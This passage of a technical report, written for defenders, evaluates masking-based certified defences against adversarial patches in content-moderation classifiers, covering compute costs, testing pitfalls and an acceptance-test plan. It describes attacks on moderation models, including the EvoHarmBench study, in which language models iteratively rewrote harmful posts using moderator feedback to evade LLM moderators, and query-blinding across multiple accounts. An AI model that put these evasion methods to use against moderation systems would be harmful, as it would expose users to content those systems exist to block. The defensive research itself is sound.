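Most of the work in the 36 passes is repetitive, because the copies are identical outside their masks. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, reduce the repetition by masking the picture partway through the network:

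1. The first part of the network processes the unmasked picture once and turns it into features, which are numbers describing its regions.
2. The defence makes copies of the features and hides a different block in each.
3. The rest of the network processes each copy and gives an answer.
4. Double masking combines the answers.

This wouldn't work with an ordinary vision transformer. Every region exchanges information with every other in each layer, so a patch in one corner could change all the features, and no mask could remove its influence. PatchCURE prevents this by giving the first part of the network a small receptive field, meaning that only a small area of the picture can affect each feature. In one version, the first part divides the picture into seven strips, each 32 pixels wide, and exchanges information only within a strip.

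If a patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, the largest number of fields the patch can touch along one axis is:

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

For a 32-pixel patch and these strips, this is 63/32, which rounds up to 2. Six masks, each hiding two neighbouring strips, therefore cover every possible position of the patch, but each mask hides two sevenths (about 29%) of the picture's features.

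The developer can choose how many of the network's 12 main layers work within strips. If all 12 do, only averaging the features and one simple calculation remain, and repeating these for each mask takes almost no compute. Restricting fewer layers to strips lets the later ones combine evidence from the whole picture, but the defence then has to repeat those later layers for every mask.

The table shows ImageNet results for a patch covering 2% of the picture. The two PatchCleanser rows show its faster and its more accurate settings.

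| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified robust accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, 12 layers within strips | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 11 layers | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| PatchCURE, 9 layers | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, 6 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, more accurate | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

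The fastest version of PatchCURE runs at almost the same speed as the undefended classifier. It is 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser, but its certified robust accuracy is 17 points lower. The settings in between are a poor choice for a defender who mainly wants certified robustness, because going from 12 layers to 6 cuts the speed by more than 80% and raises certified robust accuracy by only about 3 points.

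The loss can be larger when the label depends on small details. On house numbers, the six-layer version had a certified robust accuracy of 33.8%, compared with 71.7% for PatchCleanser in its own paper. The models and patch sizes differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A platform that needs to find small weapons or symbols will therefore probably get worse results than those reported on ImageNet. The fastest version was also the most sensitive to larger patches.

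PatchCURE is more attractive when an evader may use two patches, because PatchCleanser would then need 666 mask combinations in the first round alone. A PatchCURE version that uses small squares instead of strips still processed 164.6 images a second when set up to defend against two 32-pixel patches, with a certified robust accuracy of 34.9%.

A platform may only need an alert when the copies disagree, as in the Minority Reports defence. Xiang and colleagues also tested this alert-only approach on PatchCURE. The fastest version gave the right label without an alert for 64.7% of unaltered pictures, at 196.8 pictures a second. Masking pixels raised this to 74.3% but slowed processing to 2.5 pictures a second. Certified robust accuracy was the same for both. With 1,000 labels, the copies can disagree in many ways, so a classifier that only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" might raise fewer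 false alerts.

The one-sided rule should work on features too. If a mask hides every feature the patch could have changed, the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without the patch and produces the same output. Like the pixel version, this is a derivation, not a published result. A platform could keep its existing classifier for ordinary checks and run PatchCURE beside it, using about two passes of compute. But the developer has to modify and retrain the network, so customers of a commercial moderation service can only mask pixels.

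### CertMask's claim of linear cost

Lyu and colleagues write that CertMask's computation grows as O(n), where n is the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows as O(n²). Doubling the number of masks therefore doubles CertMask's computation but can quadruple PatchCleanser's. The notation doesn't give the number of passes a picture needs, and the two methods use very different values of n.

For a square picture L pixels wide, masks M pixels wide and a patch P pixels wide, CertMask's formula for the number of masks is:

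(a × L / (M − P), rounded up) × (b × L / (M − P), rounded up)

Here a and b are the numbers of masks that must cover each position horizontally and vertically. The main ImageNet test used L = 224, M = 48, P = 32, a = 3 and b = 2. The formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and CertMask runs the classifier once for each.

| Method | Passes if all copies agree | Maximum with two labels | Maximum with many labels |
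|---|---|---|---|
| Plain check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided rule, 36 masks | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Challenger masking, 36 masks | 36 | 71 | 71 |
| Double masking, 36 masks | 36 | 684 | 1,296 |
| CertMask, published settings | 1,176 | 1,176 | 1,176 |

CertMask needs 1,176 passes per picture, about 33 times as many as PatchCleanser needs for a typical picture and 1.7 times PatchCleanser's maximum with two labels. Lyu and colleagues report no running times, but at the speed of the undefended classifier in the PatchCURE tests, those passes would take about six seconds.

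CertMask can require much less computation with other settings. In the earlier test with a 3% patch, covering each position once instead of six times cut the number of masks, as calculated from the formula, from 1,080 to 196. It also raised the reported certified robust accuracy, though accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 2.5 points. Single coverage is enough for the one-sided rule, so a platform using that rule has little reason to cover each position six times.

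Larger masks reduce the number of passes further. With 120-pixel masks and sixfold coverage, the formula gives 48 masks for a 32-pixel patch. But when Lyu and colleagues increased the mask side from 40 to 120 pixels, the reported certified robust accuracy fell from about 76% to 62%. The lower figure is close to PatchCleanser's for a 2% patch, so most of CertMask's advantage may disappear at a similar number of passes.

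### The cost of masking a video

A two-minute video needs 30 evenly spaced frames to guarantee that one falls within a 4-second clip. Checking each frame with 36 masks takes:

30 × 36 = 1,080 passes

A plain check of 16 frames takes 16 passes. The additional frames multiply the number of passes by only 1.9, and masking multiplies it by 36. If an evader forced double masking to its two-label maximum on every frame, one video would take 20,520 passes.

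Whether a platform can run 1,080 passes per video depends mainly on the size of the classifier. The vision transformer in the PatchCURE tests would need about 5.6 seconds per video on one workstation graphics card. An intake like Kuaishou's, with 600,000 videos a day, would require 7,500 passes a second if every video is two minutes long. About 39 of these cards could handle that, not counting video decoding. At 100 million videos a day, it would take about 6,500 cards.

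A large vision-language model would need far more compute. KuaiMod uses 48 cards to process each video about once, so running it on 36 masked versions of every video would take about 1,700.

According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, image moderation costs $0.001 each for the first million images in a month, falling to $0.00025 at the highest volumes.

| Check of a two-minute video | Images submitted | Cost at the first price | Cost at the lowest price |
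|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames | 16 | $0.016 | $0.004 |
| 30 frames | 30 | $0.03 | $0.0075 |
| 30 frames, 36 masks each | 1,080 | $1.08 | $0.27 |

A customer who checks a million images a month pays $1,000. With 36 masks per image, the customer submits 36 million images and pays $22,450. The volume discount makes this about 22 times as much rather than 36 times.

Amazon's separate video service uses the same underlying model as the image service and costs $0.10 a minute, or $0.20 for the two-minute video. AWS says the image service is more expensive at two frames a second but can be cheaper with fewer frames. Masking through the video service would require 36 altered versions of the video and cost $7.20, so submitting masked frames as images is much cheaper.

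A platform needs far fewer classifier passes if it only wants to catch a patch that stays in one place beside harmful content that is visible throughout the video. It could check all 30 frames without masks, then again with a different mask on each, for 60 passes. If it chose 30 of the 36 masks at random, the chance of including one that hides the patch would be at least 30/36, or 83%. Detection also depends on the classifier recognising the harm once the patch is hidden. The method is nearly useless against a short clip that appears in only one sampled frame, because that frame would get only one mask.

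### Smaller models, audits and targeted masking

Masking runs faster with a smaller classifier, but its certified robust accuracy is lower. In the PatchCURE paper's comparison, PatchCleanser processed 10.6 pictures a second with ResNet-50, an older and lighter network, and 2.1 with the vision transformer. Its certified robust accuracy was 53.1% with ResNet-50 and 61.1% with the vision transformer.

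A platform could run a small classifier on the masked copies and use a large model to check its flags. The large model should receive the flagged masked copy as well as the original, because the patch in the original might mislead the large model too. The guarantee still depends on the small classifier, because if it can't recognise a type of harm with part of the picture hidden, the large model never receives the copy.

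Batching, which means sending several inputs to a graphics card at once, barely speeds up PatchCleanser. Going from one picture at a time to 32 raised its speed from 2.0 to 2.1 pictures a second, while the undefended vision transformer went from 113.4 to 199.9. A likely reason is that the masked copies of one picture already keep the card busy.

Random audits cut costs without giving evaders anything to design against. Suppose a platform applies all 36 masks to 5% of uploads, chosen at random, and gives every upload one plain check. The average cost per upload is:

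1 + 0.05 × 36 = 2.8 passes

A patched upload has only a 5% chance of getting a masked check. But if evaders use the same patch on 50 uploads, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Moderators can then search for that patch in other uploads. The audit also helps the platform estimate how common patches are and decide whether to mask more uploads.

Instead of applying all 36 masks to one upload in six, the platform could apply six random masks to every upload, which takes the same amount of compute. If only one mask hides the patch, both methods have a one-in-six chance of using it. If four masks hide it, six random masks include at least one of them about 53% of the time, while the full check still has only a one-in-six chance of being run on that upload.

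Another option is to mask only higher-risk uploads, such as those from new accounts or accounts with earlier violations. If these make up 2.5% of uploads, masking adds an average of 0.9 passes per upload. Evaders can respond by buying or stealing established accounts, so the platform should still audit a random share of the other uploads.

Posts that begin to spread widely are also good candidates for masked-input ensembling. Most uploads reach few people, so waiting until a post passes a certain number of views concentrates the computation where a miss would do the most harm. Some people will already have seen the post by then, which may be acceptable for borderline content but not for a live broadcast of a killing.

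### Two-stage checking

Many platforms already save money with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage selects items for an expensive second check. One common design bases this selection on the first model's confidence. *Efficient Omni-modal Large Language Model Inference via Per-Query Modality Selection* (2026) describes a version for questions about videos. The model first answers without the video, then runs again with it if a confidence score indicates that the first answer is unreliable. A question that reaches the second stage requires the compute for both runs.

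In moderation, the equivalent would be to run the classifier once and use masks only when the score is close to the threshold. If 5% of uploads scored that close, the average would again be 2.8 passes per upload. But this design fails against an evader who can get the classifier to return a confident "safe".

In the earlier example, a 32-pixel patch could lower the gap between "Yes" and "No" from 3 to about −4.8, which gives a score of 0.008. This is far below any reasonable range for "uncertain", so a platform that masks only uncertain pictures would release this one after one pass. It would use its masks on borderline pictures, most of which contain no patch. Widening the range doesn't solve the problem, because the evader can keep improving the patch until the score falls below it.

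The same weakness affects a filter like TikTok's, which forwards only videos similar to known harmful examples. If a patch makes a harmful video look unlike those examples, the video never reaches the second stage.

The published accuracy of that second stage doesn't account for videos the filter missed, because Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 test cases only from videos the filter had passed on to it. To measure those misses, a platform has to check a random sample of the videos that its filter released.

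The first stage can still save money if a patch cannot control its decision. Account history, user reports and random selection meet this condition because they don't depend on the pixels. Another possibility is a cheaper masked check. A platform could start with four masks, each 128 pixels wide, and use all 36 only if the classifier flags one of the four copies. If that happens for 5% of uploads, the average cost is:

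4 + 0.05 × 36 = 5.8 passes

By the same reasoning as for the one-sided rule, a patched upload always reaches the second stage if the classifier would flag the unpatched picture under each of the four masks. The second stage is then certain to flag the upload if the classifier would also flag the unpatched picture under each of the 36 smaller masks. This guarantee requires the harm to remain recognisable with a third of the picture hidden, so detection is guaranteed for fewer pictures than if all 36 masks were run from the start.

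### More reasoning instead of more masks

A platform could also spend the additional computation letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no adversarial training for the tasks tested. In many cases, though with important exceptions, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models used more computation.

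The evidence for attacks on images is less encouraging. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested a version of Claude that labelled attacked pictures from descriptions written by LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model that is not robust to such attacks. A thinking budget of 16,000 tokens did not make Claude more robust. Even with additional reasoning, the general-purpose models in the comparison were also less robust to image attacks than adversarially trained vision-language models.

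Newer models reason much better than the old ones used in both studies, but longer reasoning can't recover what a picture showed if the description has lost or distorted the evidence, as it had in the Claude test. Masking gives the classifier new copies of the picture, at least one of which contains none of the patch. A reasoning model might get a similar benefit if it could crop or cover parts of the picture and look again. It would first have to identify a possible patch, though, whereas a fixed set of masks covers every position without needing to find the patch.

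Stronger guarantees need more computation too. The certificates for live uploads that Zhou and colleagues introduced with MRCert in 2026 require checks with several masks at once. For an upload whose unmasked answer stands, a platform using 36 masks would have to check the unmasked picture and every combination of one, two or three masks:

1 + 36 + 630 + 7,140 = 7,807 passes

This takes about 41 seconds per image at the speed of the undefended vision transformer. The platform can stop as soon as an answer changes, but it must run every pass to issue a certificate. That could be practical for a few disputed or high-profile images, but not for every upload.

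## Testing whether the defence holds

### Measured results and proofs

A platform that runs 36 forward passes per image needs to know whether those passes stop evaders. Testers can run known attacks and count how many succeed. For some defences, they can also prove that no attack within stated limits would succeed on a particular test image.

Accuracy measured against one attack can fall when somebody finds a stronger one. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. It classified 96.4% correctly when the attack tried one patch position, and 93.7% when the attack tried ten positions and ran for twice as many steps. They computed the patches against the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack might push accuracy lower still. PatchCleanser's certified robust accuracy was 90.2%, which means that no single patch within the size limit could push accuracy below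 that figure.

Measured and certified accuracy can be much further apart than this. In the traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues, PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained small network classified 72.8% of patched signs correctly, but its certified robust accuracy was 1.7%. The study therefore shows only that accuracy against the best possible patch lies between 1.7% and 72.8%.

Against a known attack, a defence without a proof of robustness can outperform one with a proof. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. With one patch in the picture, a detector protected by NutNet, which has no proof, found people with an average precision of 87.4%, compared with 69.2% for ObjectSeeker, which has a proof. NutNet is the better choice against that attack, but its precision has no guaranteed minimum against others.

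Hiding parts of a picture doesn't by itself prove that a classifier can withstand attacks. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) masked a random subset of each picture and combined the outputs of two image encoders in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble*. Their model classified 49.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but a stronger attack could lower that figure.

A platform that has only tested its defence against particular attacks can report what share of flagged items got through under those attacks. With a proof, it can report the share of its labelled test images that the classifier gets right and would still get right with any single patch of a given size and shape. That share is only an estimate for live uploads, and a poor one if the test images don't resemble them.

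### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Many defences have looked strong only because their developers tested them with attacks designed for an unprotected classifier. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) attacked existing patch defences with full knowledge of the model and easily broke most of them with simple methods, which led to the first certified patch defence. Ensembles have had the same problem. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested a defence that combines answers from several transformed versions of an image, and found it less robust than expected under adaptive attacks.

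Gradient masking is a common reason that tests overstate a defence's strength. The defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker, but altered images that would mislead the classifier still exist. The attack fails to find them, and the tester wrongly concludes that there are none.

Voting can hide an attack's progress. Suppose 36 masked copies each have an "unsafe" score of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5. A small change that lowers every score to 0.94 helps the attacker but changes no votes, so an attack that uses only the final decision can't detect the improvement. Random changes to the input cause a different problem, because they make the gradient vary from one run to the next.

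### The case of Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed what looked like an unusually promising defence against perturbations. The defence gives the network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and takes a separate answer from each of several layers. It combines these answers with a rule called CrossMax, which adjusts the scores so that no layer or label dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each label. A perturbation that misleads only one or two layers should therefore have little effect.

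The defence withstood AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, and needed only one forward pass. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target label was "cat". Researchers had seen such changes before in robust models, so they seemed to be further evidence that the defence was robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack was strong enough to test the defence. They modified the model so that every test image was certain to have a misleading version within the allowed distance. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence that the defence worked.

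They then built a stronger attack from known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average while computing each perturbation, then tested the finished image on the real defence. They averaged the gradient over many runs to deal with the randomness. The table shows the share of 100 test images classified correctly, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
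| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over repeated runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Every row tests the same defence. Running PGD for many steps was enough to beat AutoAttack, and testers should have seen from this that the first result was unreliable. Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

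The attackers also made a mistake, which Fort found. In the first version of their report, a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, which made the defence look even weaker. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence. Every platform should do the same, and that program should also check that each image is within the limits.

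Someone testing masked-input ensembling should compute attacks against the average score of the masked copies, then run the attacked inputs through the real voting rule. With 36 masks, each attack step takes 36 gradient computations, so the test needs a lot of compute, but attacking only the unmasked classifier would be much less informative.

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past many patch defences, but that PAD and a defence based on a diffusion model were relatively robust. They attribute this to PAD's complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and to the diffusion model's randomness. A better attack overcame similar obstacles in the 2024 case, so these two defences may be weaker than they appear.

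### Where the patch guarantee stops

The proof that masking works depends on assumptions about the patch, the rest of the image and the harmful content. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the resulting failure may look exactly like a correct decision.

If a patch is too large for the masks, the classifier can return "safe" all 36 times, as it would for a harmless photograph, so production logs won't reveal the problem. Testers have to look for it by increasing the patch size beyond the planned limit. They should place the patch where no mask fully covers it, because averaging over random positions would hide the weakest ones.

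Several patches can cause the same silent failure if no single mask covers them all. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues evaded PatchCleanser with a patch distributed over the image, and PatchCleanser certified some of the wrong answers. PatchCleanser's proof still holds, because it covers only patches that fit under one mask.

The proof also fails if the evader edits the whole image, because part of the change remains in every masked copy. Under the one-sided rule, the evader has to keep all 36 copies below the threshold, which may be harder than misleading one copy, but there is no guarantee. In testing, this failure shows up when plain edits and perturbations succeed about as often against the defended system as against the undefended one.

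Testing whether harmful content is too small to survive masking doesn't require an attack. The tester applies each of the 36 masks to every unaltered harmful image and records which masked copies the classifier passes as harmless. Grouping the results by how much of the image the harmful content fills shows the smallest size that the defence can handle. For the one-sided rule, the share of images that the classifier flags under every mask is also the share for which the guarantee holds.

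For video, the system should log the time of every sampled frame so that testers can count cases of omission and suppression separately. They need different fixes, and adding masks can't help with omission.

### Results for several patches and other shapes

Extending the guarantee to elongated patches or two patches lowers certified robust accuracy on ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues found the same on 500 images from each of two other datasets. The table shows certified robust accuracy, with patch sizes given as a share of the image.

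| Patches covered by the guarantee | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square, 2% | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

The six shapes mentioned earlier can cover every such rectangle because a tall patch of limited area has to be narrow. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 1% of the area is about 502 pixels. A rectangle between 13 and 23 pixels high can therefore be at most 38 pixels wide, and masks designed for a 23 by 38 patch will cover it. The other five shapes cover the remaining heights. The guarantee doesn't cover an irregular patch that is too spread out to fit inside one of these rectangles.

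Two patches are harder because the classifier has to give the right answer with four masks on the picture. With 36 masks designed for a 1% patch, four of them can hide up to 24% of the picture. Certifying one test image then means checking every combination of one to four masks:

36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711 passes

This takes nearly six minutes per image at the speed of the undefended vision transformer in the PatchCURE tests. It is practical for a small test set, and a live system doesn't need to run it.

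The one-sided rule can also handle two patches if the platform applies the masks in pairs and flags an upload when the classifier flags any of the 666 combinations. At least one combination hides both patches, so the guarantee holds if the classifier would flag the unpatched image under every pair. The harm therefore has to stay recognisable under two masks instead of four. Like the earlier results for this rule, this guarantee is a derivation, not a published result. Checking every pair also gives the classifier 666 chances to flag a harmless picture by mistake.

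### What repeated attempts reveal

Evaders revise their content after each rejection, which a fixed set of altered items doesn't capture. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these revisions on text moderation in *EvoHarmBench*. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had got past platforms' moderation and that users later reported. The posts covered five categories, including pornography, abuse, and gambling and fraud.

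The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups by similarity of meaning and method of evasion. For each group, a language model rewrote the posts, received the moderator's decisions and reasons, and proposed a new strategy. The system kept the new strategy only if it improved a score that combined evading the moderator with preserving the harmful meaning. The process ran for 12 rounds.

Seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4% of the original posts. After 12 rounds of rewriting, 80.3% of the rewritten posts evaded the models and, according to an automatic check, kept a recognisable harmful meaning. In one group of posts, which advertised gambling platforms, the models missed none of the originals, so they would have scored perfectly on a static test, but they missed 85.7% of the rewritten versions. Most of the increase came in the early rounds, so even a short test with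 feedback can be useful.

Training three smaller models on 5,000 ordinary labelled posts from a moderation platform did not stop rewrites from getting through. The share that got through fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

The results also depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless text, so a tester who used only that model would have greatly overestimated the moderator's robustness.

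EvoHarmBench probably overstates what an ordinary uploader could do in 12 attempts, because platforms rarely explain each decision in such detail. But 49% to 55% of the rewrites developed against one moderator also succeeded against another without further feedback. The study covered only Chinese text and no harmless posts, so its percentages don't apply directly to images, but its method does if people check whether the altered images are still recognisable.

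### An acceptance test

Before deploying a defended classifier, a platform should test the whole system, including any lightweight first-stage filter. It should also run the same tests on the undefended system, because a defence can make results worse.

| Part of the test | Material | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful content | A fixed set, divided by policy category and by the size of the harmful region | Share caught, and share caught under every mask |
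| Known alterations | Plain edits, transferred perturbations, corner clips, overlays and short inserted clips | Attack success rate for each alteration, and for the best of several on each item |
| Adaptive attacks | Perturbations and patches computed against the complete defence, including oversized, multiple and elongated patches | Attack success rate, and whether more attack steps raise it |
| Attempts with feedback | Rejected items that testers revise and resubmit | Share passed after each round |
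| Harmless content | Ordinary uploads and near misses, such as toy guns, surgery and war reporting | False positive rate for each category |
| Cost | Ordinary uploads and uploads designed to trigger extra checks | Average and maximum forward passes and time per item |

The fixed set has to be large enough. Alecci and colleagues calculated that about 665 images are enough to estimate a percentage to within 5 points with 99% confidence. The formula is:

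number of items = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error, p is the expected share, and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With p = 0.5, the most cautious choice, and e = 0.05, the result is about 665. A platform needs this many images in each category that the classifier flags before alteration. If the classifier flags only 23% of a category, as OpenAI's service did on UnsafeBench, the platform has to start with about 2,900 harmful images.

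Measuring the false positive rate takes a larger sample because false positives are rarer. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 harmless items. Even if every attack fails on a sample of 300 items, the true attack success rate could still be about 1%.

The test should include some attacks that are new to the developers. Zheng and colleagues tested SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches, and the detector's average precision was 51.8% under one well-known attack but 4.2% under another, AdvCloak. Retraining SAC on a wider collection of patches, none from AdvCloak, raised the AdvCloak figure to 71.3%. They also found that the defence that located patches most accurately did not best restore the detector's results. The test should therefore judge the final moderation decision, even when a component has its own accuracy score.

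The platform should set its pass marks before seeing the results. Otherwise it could too easily accept a high false positive rate because the attack results look good, or accept poor attack results because the false positive rate is low. A reasonable rule might require that, in every category, the attack success rate is lower than the undefended system's and the false positive rate stays within a set limit. It might also require that the maximum cost stays within budget.

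Testers should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, threshold, frame sampling, image compression or masks. Using a fixed set of items lets them see exactly which decisions changed. Developers will gradually tune the system to any items they can see, so part of the set should stay hidden from them. User reports are a good source of new items, as they were for EvoHarmBench, but the platform should report results on these separately so that scores remain comparable over time. Customers of a commercial service should also run the fixed set on a schedule, since the provider may update the model without involving them.

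### Query limits and human review

Limiting repeated queries makes it harder to develop an attack by trial and error. The logo attack described earlier used an average of about 1,600 queries per video against one model. If a platform allowed 20 uploads a day per account, that many queries would take one account 80 days, but 80 accounts could make them in a day. The platform therefore has to look for related attempts across accounts as well as count each account's uploads.

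Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing past queries and searching them for the series of similar images that these attacks usually produce. They also introduced query blinding, a way to evade such systems. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to an attacker using several accounts. Blacklight's own method compares image fingerprints. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences such as Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading query-based attacks to as low as 0%.

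Adaptive attacks do better than those known ones. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that attackers can make successive images just different enough to avoid detection. It also warns that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. This is a serious problem on social media, where thousands of people may post the same meme. A series of near-copies that begins after a rejection is probably a better warning sign than similarity alone. Query limits also don't stop an evader who prepares the image on a public substitute model and uploads it once.

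Human review can catch alterations that mislead only the model. People checked 438 EvoHarmBench rewrites that had got past a moderator and judged 81.3% of them still harmful. The sample was not representative of all the rewrites, and the reviewers knew they were looking for hidden harm, so a busy moderation team might do worse.

Choosing which uploads people should review is the harder problem. If one in 10,000 released uploads is a disguised violation, reviewers have to check an average of 10,000 random uploads to find one. They are likely to find more among uploads that users have reported, that are rapidly gaining viewers, or whose masked copies received conflicting classifications. A smaller random sample is still necessary, because a successful evasion may produce none of these signs. Reviewers should receive the original file at full resolution along with the flagged copy. The platform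 should add each confirmed evasion to its hash database and its next acceptance test.
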